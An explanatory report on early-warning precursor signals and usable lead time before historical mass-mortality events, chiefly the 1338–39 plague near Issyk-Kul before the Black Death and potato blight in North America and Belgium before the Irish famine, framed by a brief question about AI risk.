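# Early Warnings Before Historical Mass-Mortality Events, and What Would Count as One for AI

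## What a precursor signal is and how its lead time is measured

Several of the worst mass-mortality events in history (epidemics, famines and similar disasters that kill a large part of a population within a few years) followed smaller outbreaks of the same cause elsewhere. *The source of the Black Death in fourteenth-century central Eurasia* (Spyrou, Musralina and colleagues, 2022) establishes from ancient DNA that plague killed people near Lake Issyk-Kul, in today's Kyrgyzstan, in 1338 and 1339. Between 1346 and 1353, the Black Death killed up to 60% of the people of western Eurasia. *Reconstructing historic and modern potato late blight outbreaks using text analytics* (Saffer, Tateosian and colleagues, 2024) reports that potato blight, a rot caused by a fungus-like organism, appeared around the ports of Philadelphia and New York in 1843. It reached Ireland in 1845, and mass starvation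 followed there. Rinderpest, a viral disease of cattle, appeared in Eritrea in 1887 and crossed the Zambezi into southern Africa in 1896. The historian John Rowe, quoted in the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, puts the death rate among the cattle of pastoral peoples at more than 90%.

In all three cases, a new way of dying appeared in one place before it reached another. Whether it appeared early enough to matter depends on what people in the second place could have seen, when they could have seen it, and how long they would have needed to act. The question also applies to artificial intelligence (AI). There is no record of mass deaths from AI to extrapolate from, so anyone who fears such deaths has to ask what an early, small instance would look like.

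### Why past death tolls stop being a guide

A *mortality break* is a death toll far outside the range suggested by earlier records of the same kind of event. A *mechanism shift* is a change in what causes the deaths or how that cause spreads, so that past death tolls are no longer a guide to future ones. A mechanism shift can produce a mortality break, but a new cause may kill few people, and a familiar cause can kill very many under unusually bad conditions.

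Rinderpest in Africa is a clear example of a mechanism shift. The disease was unknown south of the Sahara before 1887, probably because the only animals that crossed the desert were camels, which did not catch it, according to the Mail & Guardian. Plague is harder to classify because it had already caused a pandemic between the sixth and eighth centuries. The Black Death counts as new only if the record is limited to the preceding few centuries.

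Any forecast from past death tolls treats the next disaster as one more draw from the same distribution. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC, each with more than 1,000 estimated victims. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people and the average one 4.9 million, because a few enormous epidemics pull the average up. They model the largest tolls with a power law, in which the probability that a toll exceeds *x* is roughly proportional to *x* raised to the power −1/ξ, where ξ measures how fat the tail is. They estimate ξ at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. At that value, the probability of exceeding an already enormous toll falls only to about a quarter when the toll is made ten times larger. A ξ above 1 would imply an infinite average toll, but no epidemic can kill more people than are alive. After correcting for that limit,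 they estimate an average of 7 million.

This changes what counts as a mortality break. One epidemic in ten on the list killed more than about 6.5 million people, so a toll of ten million lies within the range, even though it would surprise anyone who took the median as typical. But the calculation is of little use for a new mechanism. Cirillo and Taleb tested it by randomly altering every death toll by up to 20% in 10,000 copies of the data, and the tail stayed just as fat. This suggests that the result survives errors in counting the dead, but not that it would survive a change in what kills people. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), a study of the same kind of record, lists the mixing of totally different historical periods among its limitations.

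The pooled record spans 2,500 years and presumably contains many diseases that were new when they struck, so its tail already accounts for new diseases to some extent. But it gives planners only a rate over centuries, with no indication of the decade or the country. A list of human epidemics also gives no grounds for expecting a million deaths from a potato disease.

Economists face the same difficulty with location shifts, in which the average around which a quantity moves jumps to a new value. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, call location shifts that a model leaves out the most pernicious source of systematic forecast failure. They give the example of the demand for money in Britain, which economists had modelled from prices, incomes and the cost of holding money. That relationship broke down when the Banking Act of 1984 legalised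 interest on sight deposits (money that customers can withdraw at any time). The useful information was in the law, and further analysis of the price series would not have revealed it. Castle and colleagues therefore separate information on the regular forces that move a quantity from information on possible causes of a sudden break.

A *precursor signal* is an observable event or measurement that comes before the main disaster and is caused by the same mechanism. A cemetery filling with plague victims two thousand miles away is a precursor of a plague, but a comet or a wet summer is not, even if many chroniclers connect it to the plague. A precursor is information about the break because it is evidence that the new mechanism is already at work. People who learn of it no longer have to infer the mechanism's existence from earlier death tolls.

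Early warning can mean two things, which the European Environment Agency's *Floods* distinguishes for rivers. It can be notice of one particular flood, or notice that floods of a given size will come more often. If the hundred-year flood becomes a fifty-year flood, for instance, the dykes are too low. A precursor signal can likewise warn of a particular disaster or show that the record people have used to judge their safety is out of date.

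### Lead time and usable lead time

*Lead time* is the interval between the first precursor signal and the start of the disaster in the place concerned:

L = (start of the disaster) − (first precursor signal)

Nobody can use all of it. Someone has to notice the signal as out of the ordinary (detection), news of it has to reach the threatened place (reporting), people there have to grasp what it is and that it could happen to them (understanding), they have to settle on a response (decision), and the response has to take effect (action). What remains is the *usable lead time*:

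U = L − (detection + reporting + understanding + decision + action)

Flood engineers have long made a similar subtraction. Dotson and Peters (1990), in *Hydrologic Aspects of Flood Warning*, a paper for the US Army Corps of Engineers, measure the maximum potential warning time from the first rain to the start of flooding. They then subtract the recognition time, which lasts until a gauge passes some level that justifies an alarm. They note that an alarm at the first rain would be worthless, because it would predict a flood every time it rained. Verkade and Werner (2011), in *Estimating the benefits of single value and probability forecasting for flood warning*, also subtract the time it takes to produce a forecast, distribute it and decide on a response. In their own calculation they treat the decision time as negligible, which is fair for a river with a standing alarm rule but would not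 be for a new disease.

Some sources start measuring lead time later than this report does. *Severe weather warnings for flash floods* (2024), a set of statistics from the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, measures it from when forecasters issue a warning to when the flood begins. Most of the delays in the formula above are over by the time a warning is issued. L starts earlier, so it is longer and is only an upper limit on the time anyone had to act.

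An invented case shows how much L and U can differ. A country lives largely on one root crop. In January of the first year, a previously unknown rot destroys the crop in a neighbouring country. Exactly two years later, the same rot destroys the country's own harvest, so L is 24 months.

| Delay | What happens | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Farmers next door blame the wet season until an agronomist recognises a new disease | 4 |
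| Reporting | The news travels from the district to the neighbour's capital, and from there abroad | 3 |
| Understanding | Experts at home dispute whether the rot spreads or the weather brings it on | 6 |
| Decision | The government drafts a budget for buying grain, argues over it and passes it | 5 |
| Action | Merchants buy the grain, ships carry it, officials hand it out | 9 |

The delays add up to 27 months, so U = 24 − 27 = −3 months. The first grain reaches the villages three months after the harvest has failed, even though the country had two years' notice and nobody made an especially bad mistake.

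Small changes can shift U considerably. If the government had kept grain in store, so that action took two months instead of nine, U would be +4 months. The formula also assumes that each step starts only when the previous one ends. If ministers had drafted the budget while the experts were still arguing, the response would have taken five months less and U would be +2 months. The sign of U doesn't fully determine how many people are saved, because grain that arrives three months late still saves many people and even timely grain may not reach everyone. For floods, Verkade and Werner multiply the damage that a perfect response would avoid by the chance that the forecast comes in time, the share of residents available to respond, the share who do respond and the share who respond effectively. With the values that the British authorities were aiming for, about half of the avoidable damage is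 avoided.

Health agencies now time some of these delays in real outbreaks. Under the 7-1-7 target, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days, notify the authorities within one more, and complete its early response within a further seven. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *Frequently Asked Questions* cites a study of 296 outbreaks between 2017 and 2019 in which the median was 8 days to detection and 3 to notification. In a separate review of 41 public health events, 54% met the target for detection, 71% for notification and 49% for response. Individual outbreaks can differ widely from such medians. In a presentation on Uganda's 2022 outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of the Ebola virus, Lamorde (2023) dates the emergence to 5 August and the detection to 17 September, 43 days later (the slide gives 46). Notification took less than a day and the early response nine days. The newsletter Global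 Health NOW (2026) reports that when Ebola returned in 2025, after health authorities had used the target to find their bottlenecks, Uganda detected the outbreak in 10 days and began to respond in one.

So delays can shrink, but these figures describe a country dealing with a domestic outbreak of a disease that laboratories can already test for. Understanding the signal takes little of the total time in such a case, but it could take most of it after a mechanism shift. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami is a physical example. The satellite Jason-1 measured the wave two hours after it set out, early enough to warn some of the coasts it had not yet reached, but nobody analysed the data until several days later.

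L also depends on which event counts as the first signal. For Ireland, L could be measured from the 1843 signal in Philadelphia or from the end of June 1845, when, according to *Mining Herbaria for Plant Pathogen Genomes*, observers first detected blight in Belgium. The first date gives about two years and the second gives weeks or months. Early signals tend to be poor, which is a reason not to choose the earliest date automatically. *Assessing time, cost and quality trade-offs in forecast-based action for floods* states the general rule that forecast skill falls as lead time grows.

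Dotson and Peters measured this with 29 years of records from a creek near Hastings, Nebraska. The lower gauge flooded 16 times. Warning whenever the flow at an upstream gauge passed 200 cubic feet per second would have produced 45 warnings, 29 of them false alarms (signals of the same kind that no disaster followed). Ten of the 16 floods would have come with at least an hour's notice. In two, the upstream flow passed the threshold only after the lower gauge had flooded, so the warning time was negative. A threshold of about 350 would have made seven warnings in ten correct, but only about half of the floods would have come with at least thirty minutes' notice.

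### What an observer can learn from a signal, and from where

An observer may hope to learn from a precursor signal that something will arrive, when it will arrive and how deadly it will be, but knowing one of these does not mean knowing the others. According to the US Geological Survey (USGS) page *ShakeAlert* (2018), an earthquake prediction must define the date and time, the location and the magnitude, and no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake by that standard. The Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's *Earthquake Prediction* also calls for the probability and the reasons. Scientists can calculate the probability of a significant earthquake in a given area within a certain number of years, which helps people decide how to build but not when to evacuate.

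The predictable parts are different for an approaching disease. Its arrival is never certain because it needs a route, and the Sahara had blocked one route for rinderpest for as long as anyone knew. Its timing can be roughly estimated from how fast it has spread so far. Rinderpest took five years to get from Eritrea to the Atlantic. Its deadliness seems easiest to learn, since people can count the dead where it has already struck. *Decision Support for Mitigation of Livestock Disease* reports that rinderpest killed 98% of cattle in eastern Africa, and a herder farther south who heard that number would have known what to expect.

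How many people would die is a separate matter, because it depends on *exposure*, meaning how much a population depends on the thing that fails or is open to the thing that attacks. Saffer and colleagues found reports that the blight had destroyed a third to a half of the potatoes in some American states, or more, but no famine on the Irish scale followed there. In Ireland, the same disease combined with what *Mining Herbaria for Plant Pathogen Genomes* calls socioeconomic and political circumstances, and around one million people died. An American farmer's letter of 1844 was therefore good evidence of what blight does to potatoes, but predicting what it would do to the Irish also required knowing how the Irish poor ate.

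Lead time depends on the observer's location as well as on the signal. The people near Issyk-Kul in 1338 had no lead time, because the deaths there were the disaster itself. Those deaths were a precursor only for places that would be struck later. Lead time is therefore measured between two places, and the same outbreak gives a different L for every town on the route. Castle and colleagues illustrate this with Captain Cook's arrival in New Zealand in October 1769. A Maori looking out to sea could not have predicted it and had no word for the cannons on board. An observer on the Moon with a good enough telescope could have plotted the ship's course and forecast the meeting, provided that the sky was clear and the ship did not sink on a hidden rock first.

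People in the place where a disaster strikes know firsthand how deadly it is, but they have no time left to prepare. People elsewhere may have years, but they can use that time only if a report reaches them and they believe it applies to them. A historian comparing the dates can see events in all these places at once, and can easily assume that people in 1338 or 1843 could too, though none of them could.

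## Plague in Central Asia before the Black Death, 1338–1347

The earliest dated evidence of the fourteenth-century plague comes from the gravestones of two small Christian communities in the Chüy valley, in northern Kyrgyzstan. They belonged to the Church of the East, which held its services in Syriac, and lived in fortified settlements on a trade route between China and the Black Sea. The larger cemetery is at Kara-Djigach, near Bishkek, and the smaller one is at Burana. Nikolai Pantusov led excavations there between 1885 and 1892, and local residents have found more stones since.

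Slavin (2022), in *A rise and fall of a Chaghadaid community*, compiled 630 of these stones (the Chaghadaid khanate was the part of the Mongol Empire that ruled the valley). The year is legible on 467 of them and ranges from 1248 to 1345. Of these dated stones, 118, or a quarter, are from 1338 and 1339. Ten of the 118 give the cause of death as *mawtānā*, a Syriac word for pestilence or great mortality. No stone from outside those two years gives a cause of death.

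### How far the deaths exceeded a normal year

The 118 stones need to be compared with the number from a normal year. In an earlier and slightly smaller count, Slavin's *Death by the Lake* (2019) found an average of 4.4 stones a year between 1295 and 1345. Slavin counted 31 stones for the local year, which ran from October to September, that ended in 1338, and 74 for the next. He infers that the dying began in the spring or summer of 1338, near the end of the first year.

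The count for the second year is about 17 times the average. This ratio is a little uncertain because the two annual counts add up to 105, but the same article gives a total of 114. If all nine missing stones belong to the second year, the ratio is 19. If a normal year produced five stones, the figure Slavin used in 2022, the ratio is 15. The larger collection has 118 stones for the two years, about 108 more than the expected ten.

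In the press account *Black Death Likely Originated in Central Asia*, Carstens quotes Slavin as saying that the 467 stones date from between 448 and 1345. The first year is almost certainly an error for 1248, the date in Slavin's own article. Starting from 448 would spread the 349 stones not from 1338–1339 over nine centuries, at about four per decade, and make the rise in burials in 1338 look much sharper than it was.

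Slavin compared the Issyk-Kul ratio with wills from European cities, a parish register from Burgundy and counts of scholars who died in Baghdad. Deaths rose to about 15 times the normal level in places where the Black Death peaked in 1348 or 1349, and to about 16 times where it peaked in 1350. These figures are close to the Issyk-Kul ratio, although wills, parish registers and gravestones each cover a different part of society.

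The share of the community that died is harder to establish. Slavin estimates about 75%, based on 41 stones of people who died between 1340 and 1345, after which the dated stones stop. He treats these 41 people as all the survivors, so 118 out of 159 died in the plague. But survivors who moved away left no stone in the valley. If as many left as stayed, the share falls to 59%, which is within the range he gives for western Europe and the Middle East. Only about one grave in four or five had a stone, and the poor probably had none. Slavin himself doubts how reliable the sample is.

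Slavin lists 13 smaller peaks in the number of gravestones in the valley between 1264 and 1337, which he attributes mostly to food shortages. The share of men among the dead rose in those crises, as it often does in famines, but fell in 1338–39, when men and women died in equal numbers. The change was largest among the young, and Slavin suspects that pregnancy made plague more dangerous for young women. Women are probably underrepresented in the ordinary record, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but the two kinds of crisis shifted them in opposite directions.

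A drought also began before the outbreak. Tree rings from the region show that it lasted from 1336 to 1339, and that 1339 was about 36% drier than average. Slavin suggests that earlier wet years had increased the number of rodents that carry plague, and that the drought then killed many of them and drove their fleas to other hosts. The geneticists who later studied the graves said they had no evidence of this link. Even if it existed, a dry year would have been a poor warning, because droughts are common and plague is rare.

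### What the DNA established

In 2019 Slavin could not say whether the outbreak was connected to the Black Death. The word *mawtānā* does not identify a disease, and he believed that nobody could match the surviving skulls to the graves of 1338–39. But Pantusov had marked stones and skulls with their grave numbers in 1886, so some skulls could be matched after all, and some were still in a museum in St Petersburg.

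Spyrou, Slavin and colleagues took powder from inside the teeth of seven people, five from Kara-Djigach and two from Burana. They sequenced the surviving DNA and compared it with a library of bacterial and viral genomes. Three of the seven, all from Kara-Djigach, carried *Yersinia pestis*, the bacterium that causes plague. The fragments had the chemical damage typical of old DNA, which makes modern contamination less likely, and the tombstones date all three burials to 1338–39. The four negative results are only weak evidence against plague, because ancient DNA often decays.

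The team then used probes to capture plague DNA from the samples and sequenced the captured DNA. They covered one victim's plague genome 6.7 times over on average and another's 2.8 times. For the third victim, they covered only about an eighth of the genome, which was enough to confirm plague but too little to compare strains. The two better genomes differed at 20 positions, but all 20 differences appeared to come from stray DNA from other organisms in the 2.8-times genome. The team therefore concluded that both people had died of the same strain and merged the data.

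Researchers compared the merged Kara-Djigach genome with 203 modern and 46 historical plague genomes. Plague mutates slowly, so a single mutation can determine a strain's place in the family tree. The Kara-Djigach strain lies at the point where one lineage split into four, usually numbered branches 1 to 4, and has no reliable mutations beyond that point. A fourteenth-century genome from Laishevo, on the Volga, is one mutation further along branch 1. Five identical Black Death genomes from southern, central and northern Europe are two mutations away from Kara-Djigach.

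This is strong evidence that the same agent killed people near Issyk-Kul and in Europe, as it must have for the first outbreak to count as a precursor signal of the second. It doesn't prove that the pandemic started at Kara-Djigach. Spyrou and colleagues note that plague can spread quickly over long distances without changing, so the same strain may have been killing people elsewhere at the same time. They had teeth from only two cemeteries, so they could not check.

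For the wider region, the team relied on records of where researchers had collected 164 modern strains from the closest older lineages. All of the strains came from around the Tian Shan mountains, in eastern Kazakhstan, eastern Kyrgyzstan or Xinjiang in north-western China, and most came from marmots and their parasites. Marmots are therefore the most likely animals to have passed the disease to people. This assumes that the lineages lived in roughly the same places seven centuries ago, and the team concedes that they may not have.

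To date the split, the researchers counted mutations on the branches of the tree and used genomes of known age, including the new one from 1338–39, to calibrate how fast mutations accumulate. They estimated that the strain diverged between 1308 and 1339, and that branch 1 separated from the other three between 1317 and 1345 (both 95% intervals). A second program, which unlike the first can handle a split into more than two branches at once, gave 1316 to 1340. By these estimates, the new strain was at most a few decades old when it reached the settlement.

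### The thirteenth-century alternative

Slavin has written that this study settled the old debate about the origin of the Black Death. Several medical historians disagree. In *The Four Black Deaths*, Green (2020) argued that plague's split into four branches, which geneticists call the "Big Bang", happened more than a century before the Black Death. She compared where descendants of each branch live today with human activity in and around the region where plague emerged, and concluded that the Mongols had unwittingly carried plague across central Eurasia in the thirteenth century. In this account, the pandemic of the 1340s started from animal populations somewhere between the Caucasus and the Volga that had picked up the bacterium long before.

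The historian Robert Hymes had already proposed that Mongol armies took plague into northern China in the early thirteenth century, during their war against the Jin state. Chinese sources mention epidemics among the soldiers. Green and Nahyan Fancy later argued that plague was present when the Mongols took Baghdad in 1258. The genetic dating available at the time fitted this chronology. A 2013 estimate put the split between 1142 and 1339, with a midpoint of 1268, and a later recalculation moved the midpoint back to about 1238.

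The Kara-Djigach genome is the main evidence against this. If the common ancestor of all four branches was still infecting people in 1338, the simplest explanation is that the branches had only just begun to separate. That explanation depends on plague mutating at a fairly steady rate. A strain could in principle circulate among marmots for a century with hardly any change, and the 1338 genome would then be an old form that had survived alongside its descendants. *Phylogeography of the second plague pandemic* (Spyrou, Keller and colleagues, 2019) showed that the rate does vary, finding that one plague lineage in early modern Europe had accumulated about twice as many mutations as another over roughly the same period.

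In 2022, Spyrou and colleagues used a model in which the mutation rate can differ between lineages, and their date range still begins only in 1308. Their date is therefore better supported than the thirteenth-century one, which rests on earlier, looser estimates and disputed readings of chronicles. But it dates only one split in the plague family tree. Older lineages existed and could infect people, so an outbreak in the 1250s is compatible with a split in the 1320s, though it would have been a different strain from the one that later reached Europe.

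The chroniclers' evidence is still disputed. Brack and colleagues reexamined the sources on Baghdad and rejected the case for plague there. Green and Fancy replied in *Plague history, Mongol history, and the processes of focalisation* (2025), which describes the decades before the Black Death as its "prodromal stage", a medical term for the mild symptoms that precede an illness. They suggest that plague settled into rodent populations in western Asia long before the Black Death, with occasional outbreaks among animals and people.

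In *Straining the History of Infectious Diseases*, the abstract of a lecture given in June, Green (2026) goes further, arguing that at least two strains killed Europeans in the 1340s. One came from the Mediterranean, and the other had entered north-eastern Europe more than half a century earlier. The 2019 study casts some doubt on this, because its Black Death genomes from France, Spain, England, Norway and Germany were identical. Where other researchers had reported differences, its team found signs of contamination or decayed DNA. But none of those places is in north-eastern Europe, so the study does not directly test her claim.

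The value of the earlier outbreaks as a warning depends on which side is right. If Spyrou and Slavin are right, the new strain's first outbreak came about eight years before it struck the Black Sea. If Green and Fancy are right, western Asia had outbreaks for several generations, and most were not followed by anything like the Black Death for decades. The lead time would then be much longer, but each outbreak would have been a much weaker reason to expect a disaster soon.

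### From the Tian Shan to the Black Sea

How plague travelled west is still partly guesswork. Slavin's *From Tian Shan to Crimea* (2023) divides the journey into a slow phase, from about 1338–41 to 1345, and a fast one in 1345–46, after the disease had entered the lands of the Golden Horde, the Mongol state on the Volga and the steppe north of the Black Sea. Slavin thinks that merchants' networks carried it, and that political turmoil and the collapse of trade in the Chaghadaid khanate slowed it. Medieval.eu, summarising an article by Hannah Barker, also gives about seven years for the journey from Issyk-Kul to the Venetian colony of Tana on the Sea of Azov and to Solgat in the Crimea. From there plague spread to Constantinople and the large Mediterranean ports. It took about seven years to cover the first two thousand miles, but only about three to get from the Crimea to Norway by a much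 longer route. An observer who assumed it would keep spreading at its early speed would have expected it to reach western Europe many years later than it did.

### Who heard of it before 1347

Slavin (2022), in *Black death*, traces the idea that the Black Death came from the east to writers of the time in both Europe and the Islamic world. The best-known is Ibn al-Wardi, a Syrian who died of plague in 1349. In his essay on the epidemic, plague begins in a "land of darkness" and spreads for fifteen years through China, India and Central Asia before reaching the Mediterranean. Counting back fifteen years from when he wrote gives about 1333, not far from the date on the tombstones. But the essay is an elaborate literary piece that personifies plague, and he wrote it after the disease had arrived. It is therefore poor evidence for the route and no evidence that anyone in Syria expected plague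 in 1340.

News could certainly have travelled. The Florentine merchant Francesco Pegolotti described the road from Tana to China in the 1320s and 1330s as perfectly safe by day and night. Al-Umari, a scholar and official in the Mamluk sultanate of Egypt and Syria, wrote that merchants from both countries flocked to the Chaghadaid khanate after its ruler Tarmashirin (1331–34) abolished customs duties for Muslims. Two hoards near Kara-Djigach contained coins from Bukhara, Samarkand and northern Iran. News could also have travelled through the Church of the East, whose head was in Baghdad, about as far from Issyk-Kul as Chicago is from Los Angeles, according to Christianity Today. A bishop there might have learned that a congregation had lost most of its members.

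These connections were failing at about the time they could have carried news of the deaths. The tax privilege for Muslim merchants seems to have lapsed under Changshi, who ruled from 1335 to 1338. A new ruler persecuted Christians in 1339–40, rival claimants fought over the throne, and another war began in 1343. The congregation left no dated gravestone after 1345. Historians have found no letter, chronicle or merchant's report from the Golden Horde, the Black Sea ports, Egypt or Italy that mentioned the deaths near Issyk-Kul before plague reached the Black Sea.

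The closest thing to a warning is a complaint about trade. In March 1345 two Venetian envoys at Caffa, the Genoese port in the Crimea, wrote that "the road of the Middle Empire is totally ruined", and much worse than before. Slavin quotes the passage in *Death by the Lake* and leaves open whether the outbreak had contributed. The quoted words do not mention disease, and war could have ruined the road by itself. Even if plague had emptied some of the settlements along it, a reader in Venice could not have learned that from the letter. He could see only an interruption in the supply of silk and spices.

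That changed in 1346, when the dying reached towns that foreigners visited. Russian chronicles record a great mortality that year in the lower Volga region, including Sarai, the capital of the Golden Horde. Ibn al-Wardi's chronicle, which is more sober than his essay, dates plague in the Golden Horde to the autumn of 1346 and repeats a merchant's report that a judge in the Crimea had counted 85,000 dead. The Italian notary Gabriele de' Mussis described the Mongol army falling sick while it besieged Caffa. All these accounts probably took their present form after the event, and the death toll may be exaggerated. But Genoese merchants were inside Caffa during the siege, so by the end of 1346 at least some Italians knew first-hand of an extraordinary mortality.

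The two starting points can be compared using Slavin's dates for the arrival of plague. The last column of the table is counted from the siege of Caffa in late 1346.

| Place | Plague arrives | Time since the Issyk-Kul outbreak (summer 1338) | Time since the siege of Caffa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caffa | late 1346 | about 8 years | none |
| Constantinople | May 1347 | about 9 years | about half a year |
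| Dorset, England | late June 1348 | 10 years | about a year and a half |
| Bergen, Norway | autumn 1349 | about 11 years | almost 3 years |

The third column gives the lead time that modern geneticists can reconstruct. The fourth is closer to the lead time contemporaries could have used, but still overstates it, because news took months to get from the Crimea to England and often came on the same ships as the disease. Ships from the Black Sea and their crews most likely brought both the news and the disease to Constantinople and Sicily.

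A well-informed Venetian in the winter of 1346 could have learned that a disease was killing enormous numbers of people in the Golden Horde, but he had little reason to think it would do the same in Venice. Western Europe had not seen a plague pandemic for some six hundred years, and nobody knew about the bacterium or that fleas helped spread it. The deaths he heard of had struck an army in camp and towns on the steppe, far from Venice.

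## Potato blight in North America and Belgium before the Irish famine, 1843–1846

News of potato blight travelled much better than news of plague had. From 1843, American farmers described the disease in newspapers and in letters to a government office, and a Boston botanist's account later appeared in a British gardening weekly. But Americans disagreed about the cause, so they could not tell anyone abroad what it was.

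### How the disease spreads

The water mould *Phytophthora infestans* causes potato blight. A spore lands on a wet potato leaf, grows into it and soon produces new spores, which the wind carries to other plants. In damp, mild weather, the disease damages the leaves and stalks first and then the tubers, according to *How the blight spread*, an interactive map by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Rain provides the moisture that spores need to infect a leaf and washes them down to the tubers.

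In *The early days of late blight*, Birch and Cooke (2013) put the blight's generation time at as little as a few days during the growing season. If, for illustration, each infected plant infected ten others every five days, one diseased plant would lead to a million in a month. A Dutch observer in 1845 saw whole fields change their appearance within a few days.

Wind spreads the disease within a season, and tubers carry it from one year to the next. The organism can survive the winter in tubers that farmers store for planting, throw on a heap or miss at harvest, so a dry summer slows an epidemic but may not end it. Infected plant material, including tubers, is also the main way the disease reaches new regions, according to *Historic Late Blight Outbreaks Caused by a Widespread Dominant Lineage* (Saville, Martin and Ristaino, 2016).

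*Mining Herbaria for Plant Pathogen Genomes* attributes the severity of the 1840s potato blight epidemic to extremely susceptible varieties, such as the Irish Lumper, rather than to an unusually virulent strain.

### What American farmers reported

The United States had no department of agriculture yet, so the Patent Office collected crop news from growers and newspapers and printed it in annual reports. Saffer and colleagues scanned the reports for 1843 to 1845 and searched them for words such as "rot", "murrain" (an old word for cattle plague) and "evil" near the word "potato". They used software to map the place names in these passages, and specialists checked each point.

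They found the disease in five places in 1843, each in a different state, and in 107 places in 1844. They found it in only 53 places in 1845, but the affected area was still growing. They found it in six more states and Nova Scotia in 1844, then in another four states and New Brunswick in 1845, for a total of 17 states and provinces, as far west as Illinois. The article lists Connecticut among the first five states in one passage and Massachusetts instead in another.

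These counts depend on who wrote to Washington as well as on where the potatoes rotted. A farmer who had read about the disease in 1843 was more likely to report it in 1844, so the rise from 5 to 107 probably exaggerates the spread. The word "rot" is also ambiguous, because an older disease, dry rot, was spoiling potatoes in the same period. The widening area is better evidence of spread than the number of points, though it has the same weaknesses.

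J. E. Teschemacher, an amateur botanist in Boston, came closest to the right explanation. He examined diseased potatoes under a microscope and found a fungus. The 1844 report describes its "seeds" as invisible to the naked eye, carried by the wind, and able to cause the disease when they fell on a potato in moist conditions. This is close to the modern account, except for the assumption that the fungus had come from Europe. Teschemacher later published his findings in the Gardeners' Chronicle, a British weekly.

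His explanation appeared in the Patent Office reports among several others. Some writers blamed insects or poor nutrition. Others thought that a peculiar state of the atmosphere burst the plant's sap vessels, or that potatoes had lost their vitality after generations of planting from tubers instead of true seed. Many who accepted that a fungus was present thought it was a result of the rot.

Some real observations supported the mistaken theories that bad weather or worn-out varieties caused the blight. Damp weather favoured the disease, and some varieties suffered more than others, with the long-cultivated Chenango potato among the worst affected. A farmer could therefore find evidence for either theory in his own fields.

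The remedies were just as hard to judge. One grower treated his seed potatoes and soil with lime and reported that not one potato had rotted, but the disease may have missed his field by chance. Growers also tried salt, ash, sulphur, tobacco juice and a copper solution for seed tubers, about four decades before the first effective fungicide, which also contained copper.

### The same lineage on both continents

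Saville and colleagues analysed 183 samples of the pathogen to find out whether the same strain struck both continents. Of these, 66 came from historic collections of dried plants. They compared 12 short repeated stretches of DNA whose length differs between strains. All the historic samples from the United States and Europe fell into a single genetic group, which they named FAM-1.

Another team sequenced the pathogen's genome from 11 leaves collected in Ireland, Great Britain, Germany and Canada between 1845 and 1896. Birch and Cooke report that all 11 samples belonged to one lineage, which the sequencing team called HERB-1. The two names come from different genetic methods but appear to describe the same nineteenth-century strain.

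A third group had compared samples from 1845 and 1889 and concluded that several lineages had reached Europe. *Mining Herbaria for Plant Pathogen Genomes* reanalysed the data from both genome studies and found that the historic leaf samples all belonged to one lineage, by the standard of two well-known modern lineages. The genetic distances between the historic samples ranged from 0.008 to 0.013, while samples within the modern lineages differed by 0.017 and 0.024.

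The oldest surviving American specimen dates from 1855, so the link to 1843 is an inference. The inference is reasonable because FAM-1 was widespread in the United States for almost a century and there is no sign that it replaced an earlier strain there in the 1840s.

The route to Europe is less certain. Clemson University's *The Biogeography of the Irish Potato Famine* names the United States as the likely source. But in NC State's *Study Provides Evidence on Movement of Potato Famine Pathogen*, Jean Ristaino, who took part in the FAM-1 study, says the infected potatoes could have come from the United States or on ships from South America. A South American route fits the finding that FAM-1 also groups with the oldest Colombian samples, from 1913 and 1929. The route would have mattered to a government trying to keep the disease out, because a ban on potatoes from the United States would not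 have stopped infected potatoes arriving from Peru.

The Patent Office reports also contain hints that the disease existed before 1843. According to a letter in the 1844 report, farmers in Nova Scotia, who shipped potatoes to Boston, had "long been acquainted with the disease" and called it the rot. In the 1845 report, Joachim Acosta wrote that the disease was very common on the high plain of Bogotá, where it was destructive in wet seasons and returned every year in damp spots.

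If Acosta meant the same disease, the first warning sign appeared well before 1843, perhaps decades earlier. Neither letter is reliable enough to set a date, because farmers could have used the word "rot" for several diseases. The Colombian DNA makes the Bogotá report more plausible, but those samples are nearly seventy years younger than Acosta's letter.

### The crossing to Europe

The blight may have been in Europe a year before anyone recognised an epidemic. In 1844 the Belgian government, hoping to replace potato stocks weakened by older diseases, planted tubers from North America on a farm at Cureghem. Some of the plants developed odd brown flecks, and some of the harvest rotted in storage. That year the botanist Desmazières saw what was probably the same disease in northern France. Historians have suggested that the pathogen had arrived by then, possibly as early as 1843. No government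 treated these cases as a warning.

The epidemic began near Courtrai in June 1845. Vanhaute, Paping and Ó Gráda, in *The European subsistence crisis of 1845–1850*, trace its path over the following weeks through the Netherlands and parts of northern France to the nearby English coast. After mid-August it appeared in western Germany, southern Denmark, the rest of England and eastern Ireland. It did not reach all of Ireland until after mid-September.

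The table gives the time from each sign to the blight's arrival in eastern Ireland, around the beginning of September 1845, and to the steep rise in Irish deaths that began in autumn 1846 (counted from October).

| Sign | Date | Time until blight in Ireland | Time until the rise in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports around Philadelphia and New York | 1843 | about 2 years | about 3 years |
| Suspected cases in Belgium and France | 1844 | about 1 year | about 2 years |
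| Outbreak near Courtrai | end of June 1845 | about 2 months | about 15 months |
| Blight on the English coast | by mid-August 1845 | 2 to 3 weeks | about 14 months |
| Blight in eastern Ireland | early September 1845 | none | about 13 months |

The first interval is the time in which someone might have protected the Irish crop of 1845, and the second is the lead time for the famine as a mortality break. Most of the first interval passed while the disease was still in North America. Once in Belgium, the epidemic took about two months to spread the roughly 700 kilometres to Ireland. According to Clemson University, nobody knows whether diseased potatoes or airborne spores carried it there. If spores did, closing Irish ports to foreign potatoes in July 1845 would have made no difference.

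### The year between two Irish harvests

The blight came late enough in 1845 to leave most of the Irish crop usable. Vanhaute and colleagues estimate that potato yields were about 30% below normal that year and about 88% below in 1846. The 1845 failure was therefore a precursor of the 1846 failure, preceding it by about a year. Unlike the American outbreaks, it happened where the officials who would have to respond could see it.

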